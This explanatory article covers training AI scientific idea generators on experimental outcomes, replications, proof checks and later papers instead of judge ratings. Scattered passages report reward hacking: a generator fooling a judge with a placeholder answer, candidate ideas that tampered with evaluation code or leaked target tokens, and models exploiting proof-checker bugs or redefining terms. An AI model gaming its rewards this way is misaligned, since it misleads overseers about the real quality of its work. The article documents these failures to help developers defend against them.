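# Training scientific idea generators on downstream outcomes instead of judged promise

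## From judged promise to measured outcomes

An idea generator is an AI system that proposes research ideas, such as hypotheses, questions or methods. Most are large language models. A typical one receives a research question and a summary of the relevant papers, then writes a short proposal that describes the problem, a method and experiments to test it. Generators can write proposals far faster than anyone can try them, so someone has to decide which ones count as good, both when choosing ideas to pursue and when training the generator.

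Idea generators are usually trained on judged promise, a rating that people or another AI model give an idea before anyone has tested it. An outcome reward is instead a training score computed from what happened after the idea was proposed, such as whether the experiment worked, another group replicated it, or later papers took the same approach. Outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, but there is evidence that ratings of untested ideas are a poor guide to how the ideas turn out.

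### How scores change a generator

Both approaches usually use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. For each prompt, the generator writes several ideas, each idea receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write ideas like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ideas like the low-scoring ones.

One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each prompt it samples a group of answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives each answer an "advantage":

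$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The example here uses four ideas for one research question, with invented scores from 1 to 10. Both scoring columns have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Idea | Judge's rating | Advantage | Score after the experiment | Advantage |
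|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.67 | 3 | −0.33 |
| B | 3 | −0.33 | 9 | +1.67 |
| C | 3 | −0.33 | 3 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.00 |

The generator drifts towards ideas like A when trained on the ratings and towards ideas like B when trained on the experiments. The two cases use the same algorithm and differ only in where the numbers come from.

The advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The best of four bad ideas is therefore still reinforced, while a group with identical scores provides no learning signal. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if $k$ of $G$ answers succeed under yes-or-no rewards, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is zero when all succeed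 or all fail.

This matters for research because most ideas fail. If one idea in twenty works, a group of eight contains no success about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$), and those eight experiments do not update the generator. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at this success rate, a group needs 69 ideas to recover 95% of the learning signal that a very large group would give.

A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, because dividing by a small number inflates the advantages in groups whose scores hardly differ. Without that division, the ratings in the table would give advantages of +5, −1, −1 and −3.

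### Reward models and Goodhart's law

When the real score is slow or expensive to get, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict it, and use those predictions to train the first model. The predictions are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Citation counts and judges' opinions are proxies for scientific value.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model's scores as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model against the smaller models. The ground-truth score rose at first and later fell.

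The simplest method generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gain in true score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range past the peak, where a higher proxy score means a lower true score.

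Random error in a proxy does less damage. Suppose a judge's errors vary as much from idea to idea as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve. An idea rated 4 points above average then has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. Under these assumptions, a higher rating still means a better idea on average. Optimizing the proxy lowers true quality only if the proxy has another kind of error, such as a flaw that optimization can exploit.

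### Training on judged promise

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a judge model's opinion of its proposals. The judge answers yes or no to each item on a nine-item checklist, and the reward is the number of yeses. Five items concern substance: whether the proposal builds on established work, is feasible, states a specific question, names its risks and describes a method that could refute the claim. The other four concern layout, writing, innovation and length. The judge also writes a correction for every failed item, which the generator uses to revise its draft.

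Taken literally, the paper's scoring formula can reward a weaker proposal more than a flawless one, which matters to anyone copying the scheme. Once a proposal passes four of the five substantive items, the formula counts only those five, so that polish doesn't dilute the signal. A flawless proposal therefore earns 5 points, while one that passes three substantive items and all four others earns 7.

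The trained model improved on the checklist, but nobody ran any of the proposed experiments. On 96 held-out questions graded by a different judge model, the share of first drafts that passed rose from 85% to 99% on grounding, from 75% to 96% on writing and from 21% to 32% on innovation.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) extracted research questions from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences and rewarded their generator when its idea for a question matched the method in the paper. Two AI "analysts" debate whether the methods match, and a third model issues a 1 or a 0. The reward still depends partly on AI judgement, but comparing the idea with what researchers actually did gives that judgement a firmer basis.

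They built the debate because the generator kept fooling simpler judges. In one case it wrote a placeholder like "the answer part" instead of an idea. The judge, which had the real abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded the match. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, the final version of the debate gave no false rewards but missed 70% of the genuine matches. In a separate test on 30 open questions, experts also rated ideas that nobody had carried out. The trained model's ideas scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.83 for the untrained model's, though only the trained model could choose the best of ten attempts.

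The term "outcome reward" can mislead, because a reward with that name may still be based on judged promise. In much of the reinforcement-learning literature, the term means a score for the finished text, as opposed to scores for the steps along the way. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), for example, uses it for a training score that averages ratings of a proposal's precedence (roughly, its novelty), feasibility and relevance.

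Training on judged promise has several advantages. A judge model can score a proposal as soon as the generator has written it, at little cost, and it can score ideas that nobody has tested or could test soon. *EvoIdeator*'s training run used 4,000 separate attempts, which would be infeasible if each needed an experiment. AI judges also track expert opinion fairly well. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that, on 50 proposals, the three best AI judges correlated with the average of two experts at 0.51 to 0.59, while the two experts correlated with each other at 0.56. Comparing these figures slightly favors the judges, because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. But the judges also come close to the correlation of about 0.63 that a third expert would have with that average if they agreed with each of the other two at 0.56.

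Language-model judges are weaker on novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that language models tend to rate ideas "medium" on novelty whatever their reasoning suggests. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from a group of four ideas all rated medium. A better judge could fix this, but it could not fix the experts' own ratings if those turn out to predict results poorly.

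### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford tested this in two stages. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they asked 49 researchers to write one idea each on prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. A generator built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.64 against 4.84 for the human ideas on a ten-point scale.

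The reviewers did not agree much with each other. Si et al. split them into two halves and measured how often the halves agreed on which ideas were best and worst. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best AI judge agreed with the human scores 53.3% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) but barely with their feasibility scores (0.10).

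*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the second stage, in which 43 researchers each completed a project based on one of the ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea within them, without learning whether it came from a human (19 ideas) or the AI (24 ideas). They could change details such as datasets, but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the projects blind.

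| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after they were carried out. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score. The AI ideas' scores fell more on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Across individual ideas, scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was negative, meaning that more exciting proposals tended to lead to less exciting projects.

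The reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and considered how interesting that would be, while reviewers of finished projects could see whether it had worked. The latter also noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had overlooked. Poor execution is a less likely explanation, since reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. For six AI ideas, an automatic evaluation replaced a planned human one, but excluding them does not change the result.

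The study supports the claim that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it does not show that the human ideas were better. None of the differences between finished projects is statistically significant when each idea is counted once. Part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores may also be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas in this stage started at 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the rating study, and scores that are high by chance tend to fall when ideas are rated again. This might explain half a point of the drop of almost 1.9.

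The study also tested only one generator, built on a 2024 model, in one area of computer science where a project fits into three months. The findings could differ in chemistry or medicine. The final scores are still human opinions, though from people who had seen results.

No one in that study trained a generator on ratings either. The closest evidence on the effect of optimizing against a judge comes from *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026). Yang and Shi used two machine-learning benchmarks with complete tables of results, so they could look up whether any claim of the form "this change helps more under that condition" was true. An optimizer then rewrote the instructions and workflow around the generator to raise an AI judge's ratings for novelty and quality.

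The ratings went up and the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The rewritten instructions banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that experts find them obvious. This was a single optimizer run, and it changed the instructions and workflow but not the model. I would expect training the model directly to exploit a judge's blind spots at least as much, but Yang and Shi did not test that.

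### The steps of outcome training

Replacing the judge with reality is not a matter of swapping one number for another. At 103 hours apiece, carrying out the 4,000 attempts in *EvoIdeator*'s training run would take some 410,000 hours, or about two hundred years of full-time expert work. Most of the design of an outcome reward goes into getting around that arithmetic without ending up back at judged promise. The work runs roughly in this order:

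1. Choose the outcome to reward, such as an experimental result, a replication, a match with later papers or citations.
2. Where experiments are cheap enough, have an executor (a person or system that turns ideas into experiments) run them and reward the results.
3. Where the scores come from past research, correct for the failures that nobody published.
4. If citations supply the score, convert raw counts into a fair reward and look for the biases they carry.
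5. If later papers supply it, generate ideas from the literature up to a past date, and make sure the model has not already seen what came next.
6. Deal with the delay between an idea and its outcome, and work out which earlier choices deserve the credit.
7. Pick intermediate rewards for the waiting period, or train a model to predict results.
8. During training, watch for a generator that settles on a few safe ideas or learns to favour unreliable methods.
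9. Test whether the trained generator's ideas turn out better than those of a generator trained on judged promise.

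## Choosing which outcome to reward

The ideal outcome to reward would arrive within hours, cost almost nothing and measure exactly what makes research valuable. No such outcome exists, so a developer has to decide what to give up. These are the five main candidates:

| Outcome | What it measures | Time to a score | Cost per score | Labelled ideas | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
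| Formal proof check | Whether a statement follows from the axioms | Seconds to minutes, once a proof exists | Almost nothing to check, often hundreds of dollars per attempt to find a proof | Hundreds of formalized open problems, with new labels on demand | Whoever writes the formal statement, and a model that finds a bug in the checker |
| One experiment | Whether an effect appeared once, in one set-up | Hours to months | From a little computing time to the 103 expert hours per idea in Si et al.'s study | Few on file, with new labels on demand | Whoever picks the baseline, data and analysis |
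| Independent replication | Whether another test finds the effect in new data | Months to years | A second full study | Hundreds of published findings | The replicating team, and whoever defines success |
| Match with later papers | Whether researchers went on to do the same thing | Years, or none with backtesting | A few calls to a judge model | As many as there are papers | The judge, and research fashions |
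| Citations | How much attention a paper drew | Years | Almost nothing | Millions of papers | Authors, reviewers and journals |

Backtesting means generating ideas from the literature up to a past date and scoring them against what appeared later.

Proofs, experiments and replications test whether an idea is right, but a correct idea can still be trivial. Later papers and citations reflect which ideas other researchers chose to work on, and those ideas can be wrong. Neither kind of score measures everything a developer might want.

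Replication datasets also can't directly score a generator's new hypothesis, however many labels they contain, because they only record whether published findings held up. Someone has to test the hypothesis from scratch or train a model on the old findings to predict the result. Matching avoids this problem because a judge can compare any new idea with existing papers.

### Proof checking in mathematics

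Mathematics has the quickest reliable outcome. For a theorem and proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that a new kernel checks all of Mathlib, the main library of formalized mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Finding the proof takes nearly all the time and money.

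Proofs from 2026 show how fast the full cycle can run. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution, with a Lean version, to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and formalized it in another 17.

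A month later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per solved problem is about eleven times higher.

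A controlled test gives a similar figure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. At that 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

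The formal check is worth this trouble because proofs in ordinary prose are often wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct".

Training against a checker reinforces any trick that gets past it, so Adamczewski and Bloom's precautions are worth copying. Their checker, Comparator, accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to a trusted copy and the definitions behind it match too, which stops a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel, in a container the model cannot tamper with.

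This still requires trusting the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. De Moura writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and points to two postmortems from August 2026. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, so a training run can require all of them to accept a proof before rewarding it.

No proof checker can determine whether the formal statement is the one that mattered. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its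 code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. A training script that checked only whether the code compiled would have rewarded all of these as full solutions.

A proof check also does not measure whether a question was worth asking. A generator that chooses its own statements can earn full reward for trivial ones, so the targets should come from a fixed list of problems. The generator could then propose a lemma or an approach for a listed problem, and a separate prover would try to complete the proof.

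Only success would be conclusive in such a scheme. The prover may fail because it ran out of money or needed a standard result that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. The groundwork can be enormous. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents took eleven days and 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof mathematicians already knew.

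### Replication as a reward

In the experimental sciences, the closest equivalent to a proof check is an independent test that gets the same result from new data. Two large projects show how much of this evidence exists.

For the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The work took over three years (Association for Psychological Science, *Report Demonstrates Need for Improved Reproducibility in Psychological Science*).

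The second project, SCORE, ran from 2019 to 2026 with funding from DARPA, the US defense research agency. It aimed to find out whether people and machines can predict which findings replicate, so its data are close to a ready-made training set. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE sampled 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started 198 and finished 164, covering 274 claims. They found a significant effect with the original pattern for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once.

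Together the two projects cover 374 findings, less than a tenth of the 4,000 attempts in *EvoIdeator*'s training run. Every SCORE claim was a published positive result, so the dataset excludes ideas that failed when first tested and were never published.

A reward model trained on these labels may not fill the gap either. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), human forecasters were 76% and 78% accurate by the best measures, but none of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective.

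#### Why definitions of success disagree

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 yes-or-no measures of replication success and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table shows the results of applying seven of these measures to an invented pair of studies. The pair uses SCORE's median figures: an original correlation of 0.25 in a sample of 206, and a replication correlation of 0.10 in a sample of 545.

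| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers succeeding | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication's confidence interval | It contains the original effect | 28.6% | Fails |
| Bayes factor | The new data favor an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35.5% | Fails |
| Original's confidence interval | It contains the replication effect | 38.6% | Fails |
| Statistical significance | The effect is significant and has the same pattern | 49.3% | Passes |
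| Prediction interval | The new effect falls in the range expected given the uncertainty in both studies | 51.2% | Passes |
| Small telescopes | The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% | Passes |
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% | Passes |

The replication's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This excludes zero, so there seems to be an effect, but it also excludes the 0.25 reported in the original study, so the effect looks smaller. Whether the replication counts as a success depends on whether the claim was that an effect exists or that it has a certain size. The measures also differ in how many papers they could cover, which accounts for some of the spread.

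Each definition would create a different incentive in training. Meta-analysis counts the original result a second time, so an inflated original result helps an idea pass. A small, noisy original study has a wide confidence interval, so a replication falls inside it more easily. A prediction interval has the same weakness, and Tyner and colleagues note that a replication with an effect near zero, or even in the opposite direction, can count as a success under it.

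A reward for significant results in the predicted direction is harder to exploit if the developer fixes the sample size and analysis in advance. The reward should also require a minimum effect size, because a large enough sample makes even negligible effects significant. But no definition of successful replication can catch a flaw that both studies share. If both use a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, the second team can replicate the result and still misinterpret it.

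### What a second test buys

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are true. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (its power) and a 5% chance of giving a positive result for a false idea. Only ideas that pass the first test get a second, independent one.

| Stage | True ideas | False ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Positive once | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Positive twice | 64 | about 2 | about 66 |

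If one positive result earned a reward, 36% of rewards ($45/125$) would go to false ideas. Requiring two positive results lowers this to about 3%. The second round adds only 125 experiments to the first 1,000, but it roughly doubles the wait for a reward and rejects another 16 true ideas, leaving over a third of the true ideas unrewarded.

Doubling the sample in the repeat experiments avoids most of the second loss. It raises a standard test's power from 80% to about 98%, so 78 true ideas survive instead of 64. The repeats then need as much data as 250 ordinary experiments instead of 125, which is still small compared with the first round.

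The calculation assumes that the effect is as large as the developer expected when choosing the sample size. First results tend to overstate effects, and in SCORE the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Detecting the smaller effect with the same power takes about six times the sample, so a developer who bases the second test's sample size on the first result will reject many true ideas.

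The share of true ideas matters even more. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, the first test gives 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the rewards go to false ideas. After the second test, the figure is still 28%. A generator with a low success rate therefore needs replication most, and it also has the fewest true ideas that a second test could wrongly reject.

### When almost every idea fails

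A low success rate causes a separate problem for GRPO, even if the outcome measure makes no mistakes: many groups contain no success at all. If each idea has a 1% chance of success and the generator writes 64 per group, the chance of such a group is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

With a yes-or-no reward, the model learns nothing from about 53% of groups. At 103 hours per idea, one group would take about 6,600 hours of expert work. Getting at least one success in 95% of groups would take 299 ideas per group.

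Another 34% of groups produce an update but contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of about +7.9 while each failure gets −0.13. The model then learns to imitate that one idea, including features that had nothing to do with its success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows mathematically that such updates are noisy because there are no other successes to average over.

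Real success rates also vary between problems, which makes things worse. Adamczewski and Bloom ran extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using varying budgets and set-ups. The model settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It never settled 63 of the others, though it completed two to five attempts on most of them. Only three of the 68 conjectures had the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs.

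A noisy outcome can hide the shortage. Suppose 1% of ideas are true and the reward comes from one experiment with the error rates above. Then 98% of groups of 64 would contain at least one success, mostly because of false positives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends logging the share of groups with identical scores from the first step. The advice is good, but here the log would show few such groups even though 86% of the rewarded ideas were false, so a developer should also retest a sample of the rewarded ideas.

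*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups with identical scores. DAPO discards these groups and samples again. This works when scoring is easy, but the developer of an idea generator has to run a group's experiments before finding out that its scores are identical. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, so it is better suited to outcomes that require experiments.

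The simplest remedy is a graded reward. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward gave points to only 21 of 6,000 answers. With six answers per group, the model would have learned nothing from at least 979 of 1,000 groups, because no answer in them earned points. Graded rewards gave points to 62.2% of answers. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) had a similar problem with groups of four and a reward for exact answers, and fixed it by giving partial credit for overlapping words.

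An experiment's result can serve directly as a graded reward, such as the improvement over a baseline or the size of an effect. But grading brings back some of the noise that a threshold filters out. If the results of 64 worthless ideas differ only by chance, GRPO will still reinforce the luckiest ones. The developer can run the baseline several times to measure how much results vary by chance, then treat smaller differences as ties.

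### Matching the outcome to the field and budget

A proof check is the obvious choice for mathematics and other fields whose claims can be written in Lean. The main constraint is the price of attempts. At $300 each, $100,000 buys about 333, enough for five groups of 64. A developer on that budget should start with problems the prover sometimes solves and leave famous conjectures for later.

In machine learning and other computational fields, the best starting point is to run one experiment per idea. Experiments can be cheap enough to run by the thousand, and GRPO can learn from a graded result. The developer can then run a second, larger test on only the ideas with the best results, and withhold most of the reward until an idea passes it.

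Researchers in psychology, medicine and laboratory biology can rarely run thousands of new experiments. A developer who can fund only a few dozen studies would do better to use them to test the finished generator than to train it. The developer can use the existing replication data to check any model that predicts results, as long as those findings are kept out of the model's training data.

For training, these fields will mostly have to rely on matches with later papers, which are plentiful and easy to obtain. The drawback is that a generator learns to predict what researchers will do next, whether or not they are right to do it. Citations are useful mainly as a supplement, when a developer wants to measure an idea's influence and has no better way to do so. Developers should not use them to decide whether an idea counts as true.

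## Running the experiment and rewarding the result

Machine learning is the easiest field in which to reward experimental results, because software can write the code for an idea, run it and read the score. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and used it to search for good ideas and to train a generator. Three of them had run the study in which AI ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. The search found large improvements. The training raised the average score but not the best one, and the generator came to repeat two stock ideas.

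### Turning a research problem into a score

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes the set-up as two functions. One gives the generator the starting code for a task, and the other takes an idea and returns a number. Si and colleagues built two such tasks.

The pre-training task starts from nanoGPT, a small open-source program that trains a language model from scratch. The loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. In the public contest this task is based on, entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Si and colleagues instead set the training time to 25 minutes for every idea, so that all runs would take about equally long, and set the reward to 1/loss. The starting code reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307.

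The post-training task starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and code that trains it on mathematics with GRPO. Each idea is a proposed improvement to that training method. The reward is the model's highest accuracy on a validation set within a fixed training time, and the starting code reaches 48.0%.

On both tasks, an idea could be anything from a changed setting to a new architecture, and a failed run earned 0.

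If an idea can change any part of the code, it can also change the code that measures success. During early development, some ideas gave the model access to the words it was meant to predict. Si and colleagues then froze all the evaluation settings and wrote a test function that makes the model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the post-training task, they put the evaluation code in a separate file that the executor could not access or modify.

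The executor turns an idea into a score in three steps:

1. The implementer, a language model, reads the idea and the starting code and writes ten candidate patches. If a patch does not fit the code, the model sees the error and revises it, at most twice. The first patch that fits goes forward.
2. The scheduler works out what hardware the experiment needs and waits for free GPUs.
3. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the scores and logs, or stops if the code crashes.

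A patch can apply cleanly to the code but implement something other than the idea. The idea is then scored on the result of a different experiment.

### What the search found

Si and colleagues first ran an evolutionary search, which changes the generator's input but not its weights. After the first batch, the generator produced part of each batch by combining earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code. For the rest, it was given a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The search began with an even split and gradually shifted towards combining successful ideas. Over ten rounds, each model proposed 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training.

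| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training results come from a Stanford course that set the task as an assignment, and the pre-training results come from the public contest as of December 2025. In post-training, the search roughly tied with the best student. It scored 0.6 points higher, but this could be luck because its score was the highest of many hundreds on the same validation set. In pre-training, the search nearly halved the training time, but its time was still more than nine times the human record.

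The winning post-training idea, from Claude-4.5-Sonnet, removed importance reweighting and clipping, two standard parts of GRPO, and then tuned the settings. The model found this idea in round 2 and did not improve on it in later rounds. Only Claude-4.5-Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

The pre-training results also show why a generator's average and its best idea can pull apart. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas into changes of settings and changes to the algorithm:

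| Generator | Settings, average loss | Algorithm, average loss | Settings, best loss | Algorithm, best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Algorithm changes did worse on average than changes to settings for all three models, but their best results were as good or better. A search can exploit this because it keeps only the best idea, whereas GRPO pushes a generator towards whatever scores well on average.

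### What happened when they trained the generator

Si and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model. Each task had only one prompt, so every round consisted of a single large group of ideas, 256 for post-training and 128 for pre-training. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so running a whole group at once took 1,024 GPUs. The post-training run lasted 40 rounds and the pre-training run lasted 68, for a total of almost 19,000 ideas.

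The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

During training, the generator's reasoning before each idea became much shorter, although the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that training favored short reasoning because long reasoning leads to complicated ideas, which fail to run more often.

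In pre-training, the generator converged on two simple ideas. One replaces RMSNorm, a component that keeps the numbers inside the model at a stable scale, with LayerNorm. The other averages the model's weights over the course of training. These two ideas made up 51 of the 128 samples at the start and 119 at the end.

The final average in post-training, 0.343, is below the starting code's 0.48 because failed runs count as zero. A generator that always proposed leaving the code unchanged would have averaged 0.48 in post-training and 0.307 in pre-training, beating the trained generator on both. Si and colleagues also describe the pre-training gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These figures are 1 divided by the average reward, including the zeros for failed runs, so they are not the average loss of the runs that worked.

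### Why reliability paid better than improvement

The reward formula explains much of the collapse in pre-training. The best idea from the search cut the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, which adds

$$\frac{1}{3.141} - \frac{1}{3.255} \approx 0.011$$

to the reward. A failed run forfeits the full 0.307. Avoiding a failure is therefore worth some 27 times as much as matching the best improvement in the whole study.

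GRPO's advantages have the same imbalance. If every working idea only matched the starting code, the first average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran. In such a group, an idea that fails to run gets an advantage of −1.30, one that runs but improves nothing gets +0.77, and the record-setting idea gets only +0.84. Under the same assumption, the final average of 0.246 would mean that 80% of ideas ran, so the entire gain could come from more ideas running.

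Suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and performs as well as the starting code. The record-setting idea earns a higher average reward only if it runs at least 92% of the time, and few ambitious changes to a training program run that reliably.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In post-training, a failure loses 0.48 of reward, only 2.2 times the 0.214 that the search's best idea would add, yet the best reward did not rise there either. Si and colleagues suggest that the base model may lack variety and that GRPO's objective does not encourage exploration. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) also saw a generator narrow to a few families of methods when they trained it on predicted results, and more accurate predictions made the narrowing worse.

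Si and colleagues tried three remedies in post-training and stopped each early for lack of a clear gain:

- **Showing earlier results.** They added ideas and scores from previous rounds to the prompt, which made no significant difference.
- **Rewarding length.** A bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus could exceed the average reward of 0.253 at the start of the main run, so padding could pay as well as a good idea.
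- **Penalizing repetition.** A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas kept similarity steady. The reward rose, but not markedly faster than without the penalty. Counting shared words also misses a familiar method in new wording.

### The executor's skill is part of the score

The reward from an automated experiment depends on both the idea and the executor, the model that writes the code. Si and colleagues took 50 ideas that Claude-4.5-Sonnet generated for the post-training task and found that 84% produced a valid result when Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote the code, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did. For the pre-training task, the figures were 90% and 78%.

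At least 21 of the 50 post-training ideas failed with GPT-5 even though another model could make them run. If each working idea scored 0.48, switching the executor from that model to GPT-5 would cut the average reward from about 0.40 to 0.20. That drop is more than twice the gain from post-training.

These failures push the generator towards simple ideas, and averaging over many ideas does not remove this bias. Si and colleagues report that most code errors came from complicated changes or from packages that the system did not support. One failed idea from Claude-4.5-Opus proposed mixing information from the last few words into the model before each attention layer. Si and colleagues note that it resembles a technique from a recent research paper, but in training it would have received a reward of 0, the same as a nonsensical idea.

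A stronger executor should reduce this problem, and using the same one throughout makes comparisons between generators fairer. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) took this approach in *Scientist World* when testing a small generator, Qwen3-8B. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning and ideas in records of earlier AI research attempts, then applied GRPO to 1,500 ideas that already had experimental scores. GPT 5.6 Sol implemented every test idea, with instructions to follow each one exactly.

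On their scale, 0 means matching the method in the original paper, and 100 is the average size of the change that a reference group of leading models achieved. The median score on ten held-out papers was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after GRPO. This result is better than Si and colleagues', and learning from existing scores avoids running new experiments during training. But ten papers is a small test, and imitation accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

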